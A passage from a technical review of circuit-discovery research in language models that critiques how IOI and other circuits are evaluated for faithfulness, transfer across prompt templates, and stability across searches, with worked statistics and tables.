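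Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking, after S2, the usual label for the second occurrence of the subject. The subject is the wrong answer in all these prompts. Researchers have to know which name is the subject to choose where to leave the path open, so their ablation already does the hard part of the task, which is identifying the subject. This does no harm on base prompts, because John is the only repeated name and the model can find that position without help.

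Nainani and colleagues traced the effect mainly to head 8.6, Induction Heads 5.5 and 5.9, and Duplicate Token Head 3.0. They also measured how much each head's attention changed between base prompts and the variants. Within the circuit, attention changed by less than 0.05 for most heads, while in the full model it changed more for several heads, particularly the Name Movers. They take the small changes within the circuit as a sign that it works as it did before. But the ablation would keep those changes small anyway, because it removes the information about the second "Mary" before later heads can respond to it.

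One could check for such a leak directly by leaving the path open at the second "Mary" and closing it at the second "John". If the ablation determines the answer, the circuit's answer should switch to "John". More generally, a test should define the circuit's positions by a rule that doesn't depend on the answer, such as "the second occurrence of each name".

The problem also occurs outside IOI. In the October 2026 preprint *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues use the term "context distortion" for the general case, in which replacing signals outside a circuit changes the inputs of the components inside it. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by four search algorithms on four language-model tasks. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, the circuit with the better faithfulness score was worse at reproducing the model's answers on held-out prompts. When they restored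 selected signals from the intact model in 100 of the persistent cases, the ranking reversed in 96. Their held-out measure has a weakness too, because it uses resample ablation, which also changes the circuit's inputs.

### Searching again on the variants

Nainani and colleagues then looked for circuits that do match the model on the two variants. The new circuits contain all 26 heads of the original and add connections from the extra name tokens. The original has 110 edges, the DoubleIO circuit 120 and the TripleIO circuit 130. The reported overlap with the original is therefore 100% for heads in both circuits, and for edges it is 92% in DoubleIO and 85% in TripleIO.

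These percentages are less impressive than they look because Nainani and colleagues built the new circuits by adding edges to the old one. Any 120-edge circuit that contains all 110 old edges overlaps with the old circuit by 92%, whatever the ten new edges are. The figures show that a small addition to the old circuit was enough for their purposes, but not that a search from scratch would have returned the same heads.

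The new circuits have logit differences of 1.621 on DoubleIO and 0.974 on TripleIO, roughly 77% and 79% of the model's. Including the signal from the repeated "Mary" thus makes the circuit worse at the task, as it should. On TripleIO, it also shrinks the gap between the circuit and the model from 1.95 to 0.25. On DoubleIO, the old circuit exceeded the model by 0.60 and the new one falls short by 0.50, so the new circuit is barely closer to the model than the old one.

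### What "generalizes surprisingly well" can mean

Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit "generalizes surprisingly well". They base this on the reuse of heads, and acknowledge that the circuit's scores on the variants are unfaithful to the model. The first of the three transfer claims fails because a circuit is supposed to explain the model, and the unchanged circuit solves the task on new prompts without reproducing what the model does there. The stated algorithm also fails, since it cannot explain the model's remaining preference for Mary.

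The experiments support only a weaker version of the claim that a new search finds the same circuit. The same heads, with a few more inputs, can account for most of the model's logit difference on both variants. A matched random baseline would show how significant this result is. The experiments did not test state transfer.

A larger study of the first claim suggests that the IOI result is not unusual. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (preprint, first posted May 2026), Rai, Geva and Yao made 32 variants of four tasks by changing syntax, complexity or subject matter. In GPT-2 small and two models from 2024 with 7 and 8 billion parameters, they searched for a circuit on each variant with 600 prompts, then ran it on 200 test prompts from related variants. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for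 86, and in neither for 7. For IOI in GPT-2 small, they transferred both ways for none of the seven pairs. One of the larger drops was in Qwen2.5-7B, on a task about which object is in which box. A circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

Even these counts may overstate how often circuits transfer, because a transfer counted as a failure only if the borrowed circuit scored lower than the variant's own circuit by more than the sampling noise. Under this rule, the IOI circuit's score of 2.586 on TripleIO would count as a success.

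Smaller changes to the prompt can also matter. Nainani and colleagues noticed an effect of name order involving head 2.2. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a circuit for each prompt and reports that GPT-2 is strongly sensitive to which role comes first, while Pythia is more sensitive to wording.

### Searching for the worst prompts

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for worst cases only within the original task. They paired each of 1,000 ordinary IOI prompts with each of 1,000 prompts containing three different names, which supplied the replacement activations. They ran the circuit on all one million pairs and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's. The divergence is about 7, for example, if the model is almost certain of a name and the circuit gives that name a probability of one in a thousand.

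The mean was 5.15 and the maximum 14.64. In most of the ten worst cases, the circuit's top answer was "them", a natural ending for the prompts that supplied the activations, such as one in which Samuel and Adam go to the garden and Daniel gives a drink to someone. The ablation seems to have introduced an answer from another prompt, whereas on DoubleIO it protected the right answer.

These combinations mixed places and objects freely, while the original tests kept them the same in both prompts. The two researchers defend the mixing because the published explanation doesn't involve places or objects, so swapping them should make no difference. This is a fair test of the explanation, but much harsher than the conditions under which the circuit was found. With places and objects matched, the mean fell to 0.59 and the median was 0.42.

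Even then, some serious failures remained: one in a hundred combinations had a divergence above 2.49, and the maximum was 8.83. In each of the ten bad cases the paper lists for this setting, the model gave the right name and the circuit gave the subject. In one of them, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The model's top answer was "Stephen", while the circuit's was "Jacob", more than six logits above any other word.

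In the freely mixed runs, the failures were especially bad when the object was a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. A basketball also appears in several of the worst prompts, so romance can't be the whole explanation. The dataset contained only eight objects, and objects outside it might also cause failures.

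A second circuit, which completes phrases such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year, held up much better. With matched prompts, its maximum divergence was 0.60, and its top answer was an acceptable year in each of its ten worst cases. The method therefore does not always lead to large hidden failures.

Finding rare failures takes more prompts than estimating an average. The researchers calculated that 1,049 independent prompts are needed to be 95% sure that the 99.5th percentile of the sample is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. A test with 200 prompts, such as the DoubleIO test, has a 13% chance of missing a failure that affects one prompt in a hundred, and an 82% chance of missing one that affects one in a thousand.

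### Prompts the model gets wrong

GPT-2 small sometimes picks the wrong name on an ordinary IOI prompt, and a faithful circuit should then pick the wrong name too. Zhang, Geng and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, a September 2026 preprint, using prompts from the usual 15 templates. The model preferred the subject, which is the wrong name, on 884 of 100,000 prompts. The researchers scored the circuits on all 884 errors and on 10,000 of the other prompts, and counted how often circuit and model chose the same name.

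Under mean ablation, the hand-built IOI circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 15.2% of its errors. Since there were two names to choose from, the circuit gave the right answer on about 85% of the prompts that the model got wrong. Its faithfulness of 0.956 did not reflect this mismatch. Circuits from three search algorithms reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors.

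Overall agreement hides the problem because the model rarely makes errors. Geng and colleagues, whose author list overlaps with the error study's, report that the published circuit matches the model on 99.00% of test answers. But a rule that always chose the indirect object would match the model on 99.1% of the 100,000 prompts above, without containing any part of the model.

The model may make far more errors on a new template. It got 23.4% of prompts wrong when Wang and colleagues repeated both names. If the hand-built circuit kept the same agreement rates there, both on prompts the model gets right and on those it gets wrong, its overall agreement would still fall to about 80%.

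Zhang and colleagues tested whether the circuit fails to reproduce the model's errors because they are close calls, on which any small disturbance could change the answer. They paired 805 of the errors with correct prompts on which the model's lead was about equally small. The circuit still matched the model on 94.9% of these correct prompts but only 14.8% of the errors. The choice of ablation made more difference. With resampled activations, the circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors, but its agreement on correct prompts fell to 91.2%. A smaller gap between the two rates can therefore mean that the circuit has become worse at the task.

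Circuits often, but not always, reproduce a model's correct answers better than its errors. On multiple-choice science questions, a circuit with 1% of the edges in the 2024 model Gemma-2 2B preserved 80.3% of the model's correct choices and 54.4% of its incorrect ones. Errors made up 38.4% of the examples used to find the circuit, so their rarity can't be the only cause of the gap. For some of these question sets, much of the gap disappeared when correct and incorrect answers were matched by lead. One docstring circuit showed the opposite pattern, reproducing 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of correct answers.

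Zhang and colleagues then asked which missing parts of GPT-2 small were responsible for the IOI errors. They used a separate set of 60,000 prompts with 640 errors to search for additions to the hand-built circuit, and settled on 63 pairs of attention head and position rule. They tested the result on 26,000 held-out prompts, 225 of which were errors:

| Circuit | Agreement on errors | Agreement on correct prompts |
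|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.2% | 99.34% |
| With 63 additions | 75.1% | 98.93% |
| Original, output shifted towards the subject | 20.4% | 98.93% |

The last row is a control that applies a fixed shift to the circuit's output, which should have done as well as the added heads if they merely made the circuit choose the subject more often. As another control, random additions with a matching structure reached between 17.3% and 41.3% on errors, with a median of 29.3%. The selected heads clearly carry information about when the model goes wrong, but adding them made the circuit more than three times as large. The larger circuit gained agreement with the model on 137 errors and lost it on 106 correct prompts. On a fresh sample of 5,200 prompts, its agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 points, more than the 0.5 points that the search had allowed.

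Part of that information comes from the object in the sentence. For the 137 recovered errors, Zhang and colleagues replaced what the added heads read from the object word with what they would have read from "snack". The circuit then switched to the right name on 107 of the prompts. When they repeated the swap but held the output of the S-Inhibition Heads fixed, 68 of these corrections disappeared. So the object seems to influence which name the model avoids, although the published algorithm doesn't use it. This fits the earlier failures with kisses and necklaces, and it means that filling an old template with new objects does test the circuit. The 63 additions have only been tested on prompts from the original 15 templates, so they may not reproduce the model's errors in a new sentence frame.

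## Different sentence templates that yield different circuits

Testing an existing circuit on new prompts shows whether it still reproduces the model's behavior, but not which circuit a new search on those prompts would find. For each of three tasks (subject-verb agreement, IOI and comparing years), Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts in several templates, found a separate circuit for each prompt, and measured the overlap between every pair of circuits. In both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, prompts from different templates tended to yield different circuits.

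### One circuit for every prompt

Wu and colleagues used pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, such as "The keys from the cabinets" and "The key from the cabinets". For each pair, they scored each edge by how much it contributed to the change in the output, then kept the edges with the largest scores. All circuits for a task had the same target size.

The clearest result came from subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups.

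The templates suggest a reason for the difference, although Wu and colleagues don't propose it. In some, such as "The teachers the parent", the noun that the verb must agree with is the last word, so the model can tell from that token whether the verb should be singular or plural. In others, such as "The keys from the cabinets", the noun comes earlier, and attention heads have to move that information to the end of the prompt. If the two groups of templates divide this way, their circuits may differ because only one group needs that step.

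Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that people can solve such a task with one procedure, so a model with several circuits must be using redundant algorithms. They also conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because the number of possible templates is unlimited. But unlimited templates don't imply unlimited circuits, and the agreement templates produced only two groups. Circuits with different edges may also carry out the same computation.

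The evidence from the other two tasks is weaker. The IOI circuits in GPT-2 small missed the researchers' faithfulness target, so some of the differences between them may be noise. For the year-comparison task, the paper lists only one sentence template, so the prompts apparently differed in a digit of the year rather than in wording.

### A circuit applied to another template

Wu and colleagues also swapped the circuits of two agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The score below is the total probability of the right verb forms minus that of the wrong ones, not a logit difference. The prompts and accompanying text are about agreement, although the paper's caption labels the example as IOI.

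| | "The senators like to watch television shows and" | "The teachers the parent" |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.353 | 0.120 |
| Circuit found on this prompt | 0.336 | 0.072 |
| Circuit found on the other prompt | 0.257 | −0.224 |

With the circuit from the senators prompt, the model's preference on the teachers prompt reversed. Wu and colleagues conclude that the circuit pushed the output in the opposite direction from the one intended. They say it was meant to favour plural verbs but favoured singular ones. However, the prompt as printed calls for a singular verb ("the parent likes"), so a reversal would favour plural verbs.

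A negative score does not prove an opposite push, however. Edges outside the circuit keep their values from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for a plural verb. A circuit that carried no information about the change from "parents" to "parent" would simply return the corrupted prompt's score, which is probably negative. Wu and colleagues don't report that score, and the interpretation depends on it:

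- If it was −0.22, the borrowed circuit had almost no effect, and its faithfulness was about 0.
- If it was −0.10, the circuit did push the wrong way, with a faithfulness of −0.56.
- If it was −0.40, the circuit recovered about a third of the model's effect.

The circuit clearly failed to reproduce the model on this prompt, but the failure may have been a lack of transfer rather than a reversal. This example is also one of almost 500,000 possible pairs, so it shows that such failures occur but not how often.

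The opposite swap mostly worked. The circuit from the teachers prompt scored 0.257 on the senators prompt, or 73% of the full model's score. The two circuits have 712 and 754 edges and share 164 of them, a Jaccard index of 0.126. This overlap is small but well above chance, since two random sets of these sizes would share about 18 of the roughly 30,000 edges in GPT-2 small.

This example also shows a limit of structural overlap as evidence. The Jaccard index is the same in both directions, but a circuit can transfer in only one direction. When Rai and colleagues compared variants of the same task, overlap hardly distinguished the outcomes. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer.

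Rewording a prompt doesn't always prevent a circuit from transferring. On a task where the model continues a repeated sequence of names, circuits transferred in both directions for all nine pairs of variants, in models from 2019 and 2024. Whether a circuit depends on the template therefore has to be tested for each task.

### Families of prompts

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* found that IOI circuits are sensitive to name order in GPT-2 and to wording in Pythia. Its tracing method works without patching or a corrupted prompt. For each attention head that influences the answer, the researchers look for the signals that make it attend to a particular token. A signal is the part of an earlier component's output that lies along one direction. They remove the strongest signals one by one until the head's attention to that token falls below a threshold, and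 the removed signals become edges of the circuit. Two circuits share an edge only if it uses the same direction in both, so this comparison is stricter than comparing heads or ordinary edges.

The researchers traced circuits for prompts with 15 wordings and two name orders. The circuits in GPT-2 small split cleanly into two clusters, one for each name order, without clear subdivisions by wording. The circuits in Pythia-160M formed more clusters, each containing circuits from a small group of similarly worded prompts.

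Part of the difference in GPT-2 small involves head 9.9, one of the Name Movers. In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the subject comes first. Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 uses this signal to find the name. When the indirect object comes first, the correct name is not the second item, and the head relies on more general cues about parallel structure. A comparison of heads would count 9.9 as shared, although it receives different information in the two cases.

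The descriptions of these signals are only suggestive, because a language model both wrote and judged them. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals had a description that fit their strongest examples significantly better than random text. The researchers traced only prompts that the model answered correctly, so the families may not cover its errors.

The same paper translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced its circuits in the multilingual model mGPT. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, so swapping two names changed the circuit more than translating the sentence did.

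A similar division appears in arithmetic. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) studied addition in Gemma-2 2B, with problems divided into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. Sun scored every edge on each subtask, rather than choosing a fixed set of edges, and compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

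With a cut-off of 0.6 for treating two subtasks as equivalent, the subtasks formed about five families, including one for problems with a longer first number and one for problems with a longer second number. At a cut-off of 0.4, all 64 subtasks formed a single family, while near 1 each subtask was its own family. The number of circuits for a task therefore depends partly on the cut-off the researcher chooses. Sun's families have some credibility because they match differences in the model's behaviour. Reversing the lengths of the two numbers changed its accuracy by more than 20% in some cases, although addition gives the same answer in either order.

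### How well two searches on the same template agree

Low overlap between templates means little if two searches on the same template also find different circuits. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much circuits change when researchers repeat the search with different data. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on the same three tasks as Wu and colleagues. The table gives averages over models and tasks. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's.

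| Change between searches | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling from the same prompts | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets from the same source | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

The researchers used bootstrap resampling, drawing prompts at random from the original dataset and allowing repeats. They did this 100 times and searched for a circuit each time.

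Wu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that paraphrasing can produce dramatically different circuits. But in the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, paraphrasing produced the highest average overlap of the three. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the prompts for agreement, the task on which Wu and colleagues found the sharpest split.

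The low figure for the bootstrap is harder to explain. Two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size, yet the overlap is 0.561 for bootstrap samples and 0.790 for fresh ones. The datasets may differ in size or makeup. Until the cause is clear, the table is poor evidence that rewording matters less than resampling.

Some of the instability comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues calculated exact edge scores for single prompts in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation of an edge's score was often close to half its mean. With a common fast approximation, it often exceeded the mean. Edges near the cut-off can therefore enter or leave the circuit when the sample changes.

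A better scoring method can reduce this. The widely used EAP-IG moves the input in small steps from the corrupted to the clean prompt. It multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to that activation. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the change during each step by the gradient at that step, and add the results. Suppose an activation rises by 1 in a step where the gradient is 1, then by 9 in a step where the gradient is 0. The activation has changed the output by 1, which is the score the new method gives it. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 10 by the average gradient of 0.5 and gives it a score of 5.

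In tests on four GPT-2 and Pythia models, the new method found circuits that overlapped across samples at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more, with comparable faithfulness. Wu and colleagues also used this method to compare templates, so EAP-IG's noise is unlikely to explain the two agreement groups. They report that circuits found on prompts from the same template are highly similar in most cases.

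Overlap is also hard to interpret if the circuits differ in size. Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG with two settings on the year task in an instruction-tuned Llama model and got circuits of 10 and 28 edges. These shared three edges, a Jaccard index of 0.086. Even if the larger circuit had contained all ten edges of the smaller one, the index would have been only 0.36.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. This isn't enough to support a transfer claim, because resampling prompts keeps nearly the same mix of templates every time. If half of the prompts use one circuit and half use another, each search may return the same combination of the two and look very stable. Resampling whole templates, so that some are missing from each sample, would reveal the problem.

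### Sparse models

If ordinary models use different circuits for different templates, a model with fewer connections might have to use one circuit for all of them. Wu and colleagues tested this on models that Gao and colleagues trained in 2025 with most weights set to zero. The models write Python code, so the tasks were to close a string with the right quotation mark and to continue correctly after "else" or "elif". Each task had 16 templates, and each circuit contained about 5.2% of the model's edges.

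The table shows the mean Jaccard index between circuits from different templates for the larger of two dense models and three of the sparse ones.

| Model | Quotation marks | "else" or "elif" |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.369 | 0.393 |
| Sparse, 14.8 million nonzero weights | 0.306 | 0.363 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million nonzero weights | 0.312 | 0.392 |
| Sparse, 0.9 million nonzero weights | 0.342 | 0.450 |

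Among the sparse models, overlap between templates rose as the number of nonzero weights fell. But overlap between circuits for the two tasks also rose, to a level comparable with the overlap between templates on the quotation-mark task. Wu and colleagues point out that the sparsest models may reuse the same few components for many purposes. The increase in overlap between templates would be better evidence of a shared circuit if the overlap between tasks had stayed low.

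The dense model and the sparse model with 3.7 million nonzero weights are the closest pair in overall performance. Overlap was higher in the dense model on the quotation-mark task and practically equal on the other task. Sparsity may make circuits smaller, but these results give little reason to think it merges circuits for different templates.

### What averaging hides

The invented scores below show how averaging edge scores over all prompts can go wrong when two templates use different edges.

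| Edge | Score on template 1 | Score on template 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Edge A has a strong effect on both templates, but its scores cancel and the search drops it. Edge B ranks first, although it has no effect on template 2. Only edge C plays the same role in both, but a one-edge circuit would leave it out.

When the circuit is large enough, averaging tends to combine the mechanisms instead. Rai and colleagues showed this by mixing two tasks that clearly need different circuits. In the 2024 model Llama-3.1-8B, they searched for one circuit on addition problems, one on questions about which object is in which box, and one on an equal mixture of the two. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges.

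| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture mostly combines edges specific to one task or the other, although it looks like a general mechanism for both. Of its edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, and 2% in neither. A researcher who thought that all the prompts belonged to one task could not have discovered this from the faithfulness scores. A circuit found on a mixture of templates could be a similar combination, even if it had good faithfulness on every template.

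Rai and colleagues therefore propose sorting prompts into groups with similar edge scores before the search, then finding a circuit for each group. They compared this with splitting the prompts at random. They needed this control because any split yields circuits that differ somewhat. Their strongest cases were the seven pairs of variants for which neither circuit transferred to the other. Sorting produced circuits that clearly covered different variants for four of these pairs, and random splitting did so for two. For the remaining pairs of variants, sorting was not consistently better than random splitting. The method can reveal some stark differences, but failing to find groups is weak evidence that all the prompts share a circuit.

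An average test score can also hide failure on whole templates. If a circuit scores 1.0 on 12 templates and 0.5 on the other three, the average is still 0.9. Researchers have to report the circuit's score on each template and the size of the full model's effect on that template.

### How many templates are enough

Suppose a researcher sets a pass mark in advance, draws k held-out templates at random, and finds that the circuit passes on all of them. If it fails on a share p of all templates, the probability of this result is

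(1 − p)^k

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

Any larger share of failures would have produced a perfect result less than 5% of the time.

| Held-out templates, all passed | Failures could still affect up to |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% of templates |
| 5 | 45% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A circuit that passes on all five templates tested could therefore still fail on nearly half of all templates. With 15 templates, a single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 18% to 28%. A researcher who wants a bound of 5% needs 59 templates if the circuit passes on all of them, and 93 if it fails on one.

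The number of prompts does not appear in the formula. Filling five templates with 2,000 sets of names instead of 200 makes the score on each template more precise, but there are still only five templates. For an average score, the gain from extra prompts depends on how similar the scores within a template are. Survey statisticians use this approximation:

effective number of prompts = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

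Here n is the total number of prompts, m is the number per template, and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between templates. With 15 templates and 100 prompts each, n is 1,500. These prompts are worth about 138 independent ones if ρ is 0.1, about 30 if ρ is 0.5, and 15 if ρ is 1.

All of this assumes that the templates are drawn at random, which they rarely are. No list of all possible templates exists, so researchers write their own, often by making small changes to one sentence or by copying an earlier paper. In the IOI set that Wu and colleagues used, five of the seven wordings begin with "Then," followed by two names, and six involve giving someone an object. Their agreement set has 15 numbered frames, but only 11 are distinct as printed.

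Practical requirements further limit which templates researchers can use. The answer usually has to be a single token, the clean and corrupted prompts often need the same length, and the model has to be able to do the task. Templates that meet these conditions are probably more alike than sentences in ordinary text, so the true failure rate may be well above the calculated bound. Researchers can also bias the estimate in the other direction by choosing templates because they expect the circuit to fail on them.

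What counts as a different template also depends on the model. GPT-2 small's IOI circuits differ mainly by name order, so 15 wordings with the names in the same order may provide little more information than one. The same 15 wordings would test much more in Pythia-160M. A researcher who already knows that templates fall into such families should draw templates from each family and calculate a separate bound for each. A 5% bound for both name orders requires 59 templates per order.

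One way to get a random sample of templates is to write a generator that randomly combines possible opening words, verbs, clause orders and name orders, and to set some of the combinations aside before searching for the circuit. Another is to sample sentences that fit the task from a large body of text, so that common constructions appear more often. Testing on generated templates estimates the share of possible templates on which the circuit fails, while testing on sampled text weights that share by how often people use each template. The bound covers only the population that the templates came from, so if the generator never produces a passive sentence, even 299 successes don't bound the failure rate on passives.

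## Circuits that differ in structure but do the same computation

When searches on two templates return different circuits, the model may have two mechanisms, or the searches may have picked two of many circuits that do the same job. The overlap between the circuits alone can't distinguish these cases. A better test is to run each circuit on the other template's prompts. If the mechanisms differ, it should do clearly worse there than the circuit found on those prompts.

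Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues ran this cross-condition test on a large scale in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (preprint, first posted June 2026), using models from 2023. They kept the form of the prompt fixed and changed only how common its words were.

### One copying task and 75 circuits

Each prompt is a list of unrelated words: five words, a target word, ten distractors, and the same five words again. The model should then repeat the target. In a shortened version, "A B C D ... A B C" should be followed by "D". The rule doesn't depend on what the words mean, so it stays the same whichever words are used.

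The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the Pythia models' training text. Each band had 703 lowercase words, with the same mix of word lengths. A control condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. The five models had between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The four larger ones ranked the right word first on at least 92.9% of prompts in every band. The smallest did so on only 30% to 67%, so its results are less informative.

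The search algorithm, ACDC, tests edges one at a time. It replaces an edge's value with the one from a corrupted prompt and removes the edge if this changes the output by less than a threshold. The researchers chose each model's threshold on the control condition and used it for all five conditions. They ran three searches per condition, each on fresh prompts, which gave 15 circuits per model and 75 in total. Every circuit did better than 100 random edge sets of the same size.

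Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. The mean Jaccard index differed by only 0.013 to 0.032, but the difference was statistically reliable in every model. Someone who looked only at structure could have concluded that the models use different circuits for rare and common words.

### Running every circuit on every band

The researchers then ran each circuit on held-out prompts from all five conditions. The table gives accuracy for the four larger models, with the two lower bands combined as "rare words" and the two higher bands as "common words". "Own" circuits come from the same band as the prompts, and "borrowed" circuits come from the other half of the frequency range. Each own-circuit figure is the average of the published results for two bands.

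| Model | Rare words, own | Rare words, borrowed | Common words, own | Common words, borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 90.1% | 86.1% | 93.7% | 91.8% |
| Pythia-410M | 96.1% | 91.7% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Pythia-1B | 92.0% | 83.4% | 93.6% | 92.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 82.9% | 71.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% |

Circuits borrowed from other prompts solve most prompts, even though the model has to pick the right word from its whole vocabulary. They do about as well as circuits found on the test prompts themselves when the words are common, but 4 to 11 percentage points worse when the words are rare. This gap is evidence against the claim that the circuits are fully interchangeable.

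Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to circuit size. In Pythia-1.4B, the circuits found on rare words have about a fifth more edges than those found on common words, and the two groups share many edges. This explanation is plausible, but comparing circuits with equal numbers of edges would test it directly.

The edges that appear in the circuits for all five conditions form a strict core, which reached 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. A larger core also includes edges that appear in three or four of the conditions. In every model above 70 million parameters, this larger core closed at least 99% of the gap between the strict core and the full circuit, so edges found in only one or two conditions add almost nothing once the others are present. However, the larger core seems to be a separate set of edges for each condition rather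 than a single circuit. In Pythia-1.4B, these sets have a mean Jaccard index of 0.656.

In another test, the researchers added a band's own edges to the strict core. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others. The researchers describe the added edges as those found in only one condition, but they probably include everything in the circuit outside the strict core. The 0.756 gain equals the difference in accuracy between the strict core (0.124) and the full circuit (0.879), apart from rounding, and the same match appears in the other four models. If so, the test again compares whole circuits and provides no separate evidence about edges found in only one condition.

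In all five models, a band's own edges still had a small accuracy advantage, between 0.016 and 0.029. Bayat Makou and colleagues suspect that resample ablation creates this advantage, because it disappears under zero ablation. But under zero ablation, circuits in the three largest models get almost every prompt wrong, so no advantage could appear. The comparison is informative mainly in Pythia-160M, where the added edges raised accuracy by 0.127 both on their own band and on the others. Under mean ablation, the advantage in the three largest models was 0.05 to 0.07, larger than under resample ablation but too variable to be statistically significant. A band's own edges may therefore have a small real advantage.

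### Why searches return different circuits

Redundancy can make a search return different circuits for different prompts even when the model's computation stays the same. Suppose edges E and F carry the same information and the model needs only one of them. On one set of prompts, removing E changes the output by slightly less than the threshold, so ACDC drops E and then has to keep F. On another set, the change is slightly above the threshold, so ACDC keeps E and can drop F. The two circuits differ on both edges but produce nearly the same output.

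Results from repeated searches fit this account. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from two searches on the same band had a mean Jaccard index of only 0.385, compared with 0.366 for searches on different bands. Yet when the researchers ran circuits on prompts prepared for another search in the same band, average accuracy stayed within 2% of its original value in every model. Between 87% and 93% of the edges found in only one condition appeared in just one of the three searches.

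The researchers also ranked the edges with EAP-IG, the gradient-based scoring method. Between 59% and 84% of the edges found in one condition ranked too low to be included in a circuit of the same size, compared with 20% to 32% of the edges in the strict core, so most of the variation comes from edges of marginal importance.

These findings support two explanations: the searches are noisy, and several small circuits are each sufficient. They don't establish that the model has fully independent ways of computing the answer. Researchers would have to ablate several circuits separately and together to establish that.

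### Swapping internal states

Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested the full models without using the circuits. They saved the residual stream at the final position of one prompt, inserted it into a run on a second prompt, and counted how often the model gave the first prompt's target word. At the most effective layer, this happened in at least 94% of cases for every pair of bands in the four larger models. The average for pairs from different bands was within 0.004 of the average for pairs from the same band.

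They treat this as causal evidence that the internal states are interchangeable across bands. In three of the five models, however, the swap worked best at the last layer, where it only copies an answer the model has already computed. In the other two, only two layers came after the swap, so the target word had probably already reached the final position.

The swaps therefore show that rare and common target words reach the output in a compatible form, but they don't show that the model retrieves them in the same way. Swaps in the first three layers never transferred the answer. Comparing frequency bands in the layers where the answer is still forming would be more informative than comparing them at the peak.

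### Keeping a component or keeping its connections

The choice between testing nodes and testing edges changed the IOI circuit's score, and it matters here too. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected edges, while source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. If a head sends its output to 50 later components and the circuit includes two of those edges, edge-level evaluation keeps two edges and source-level evaluation keeps all 50.

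Source-level evaluation raised the strict core's accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest (from about 12% to about 97%). The core's few edges belong to many components, so keeping all of those components' connections restores much of what the search removed.

An 85-point increase is an extreme case because the strict core is deliberately incomplete. The full circuits in the same model already average 88% accuracy at the edge level, so they could gain at most 12 points on average. Extra connections don't always raise the score, since the IOI circuit scored higher without them.

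The choice matters more when researchers compare circuits. If two circuits select different edges from the same components, source-level evaluation treats them as identical, so high transfer is guaranteed even if only one set of edges works.

### A positive control with two rules

If a test finds no difference between two circuits, they may do the same thing, or the test may have missed a difference. If the procedure reported high transfer for any two circuits, high transfer between frequency bands would not be evidence that their circuits do the same thing. To rule this out, researchers need to run the procedure on a positive control, a case where they know from other evidence that the mechanisms differ.

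Bayat Makou and colleagues first tried to make one from the copying task by placing the target word before the five-word sequence instead of after it. Pythia-160M got none of these prompts right, so there was no successful behaviour for a circuit to explain. They then trained ten small transformers, each with four layers and four heads per layer, to follow two rules.

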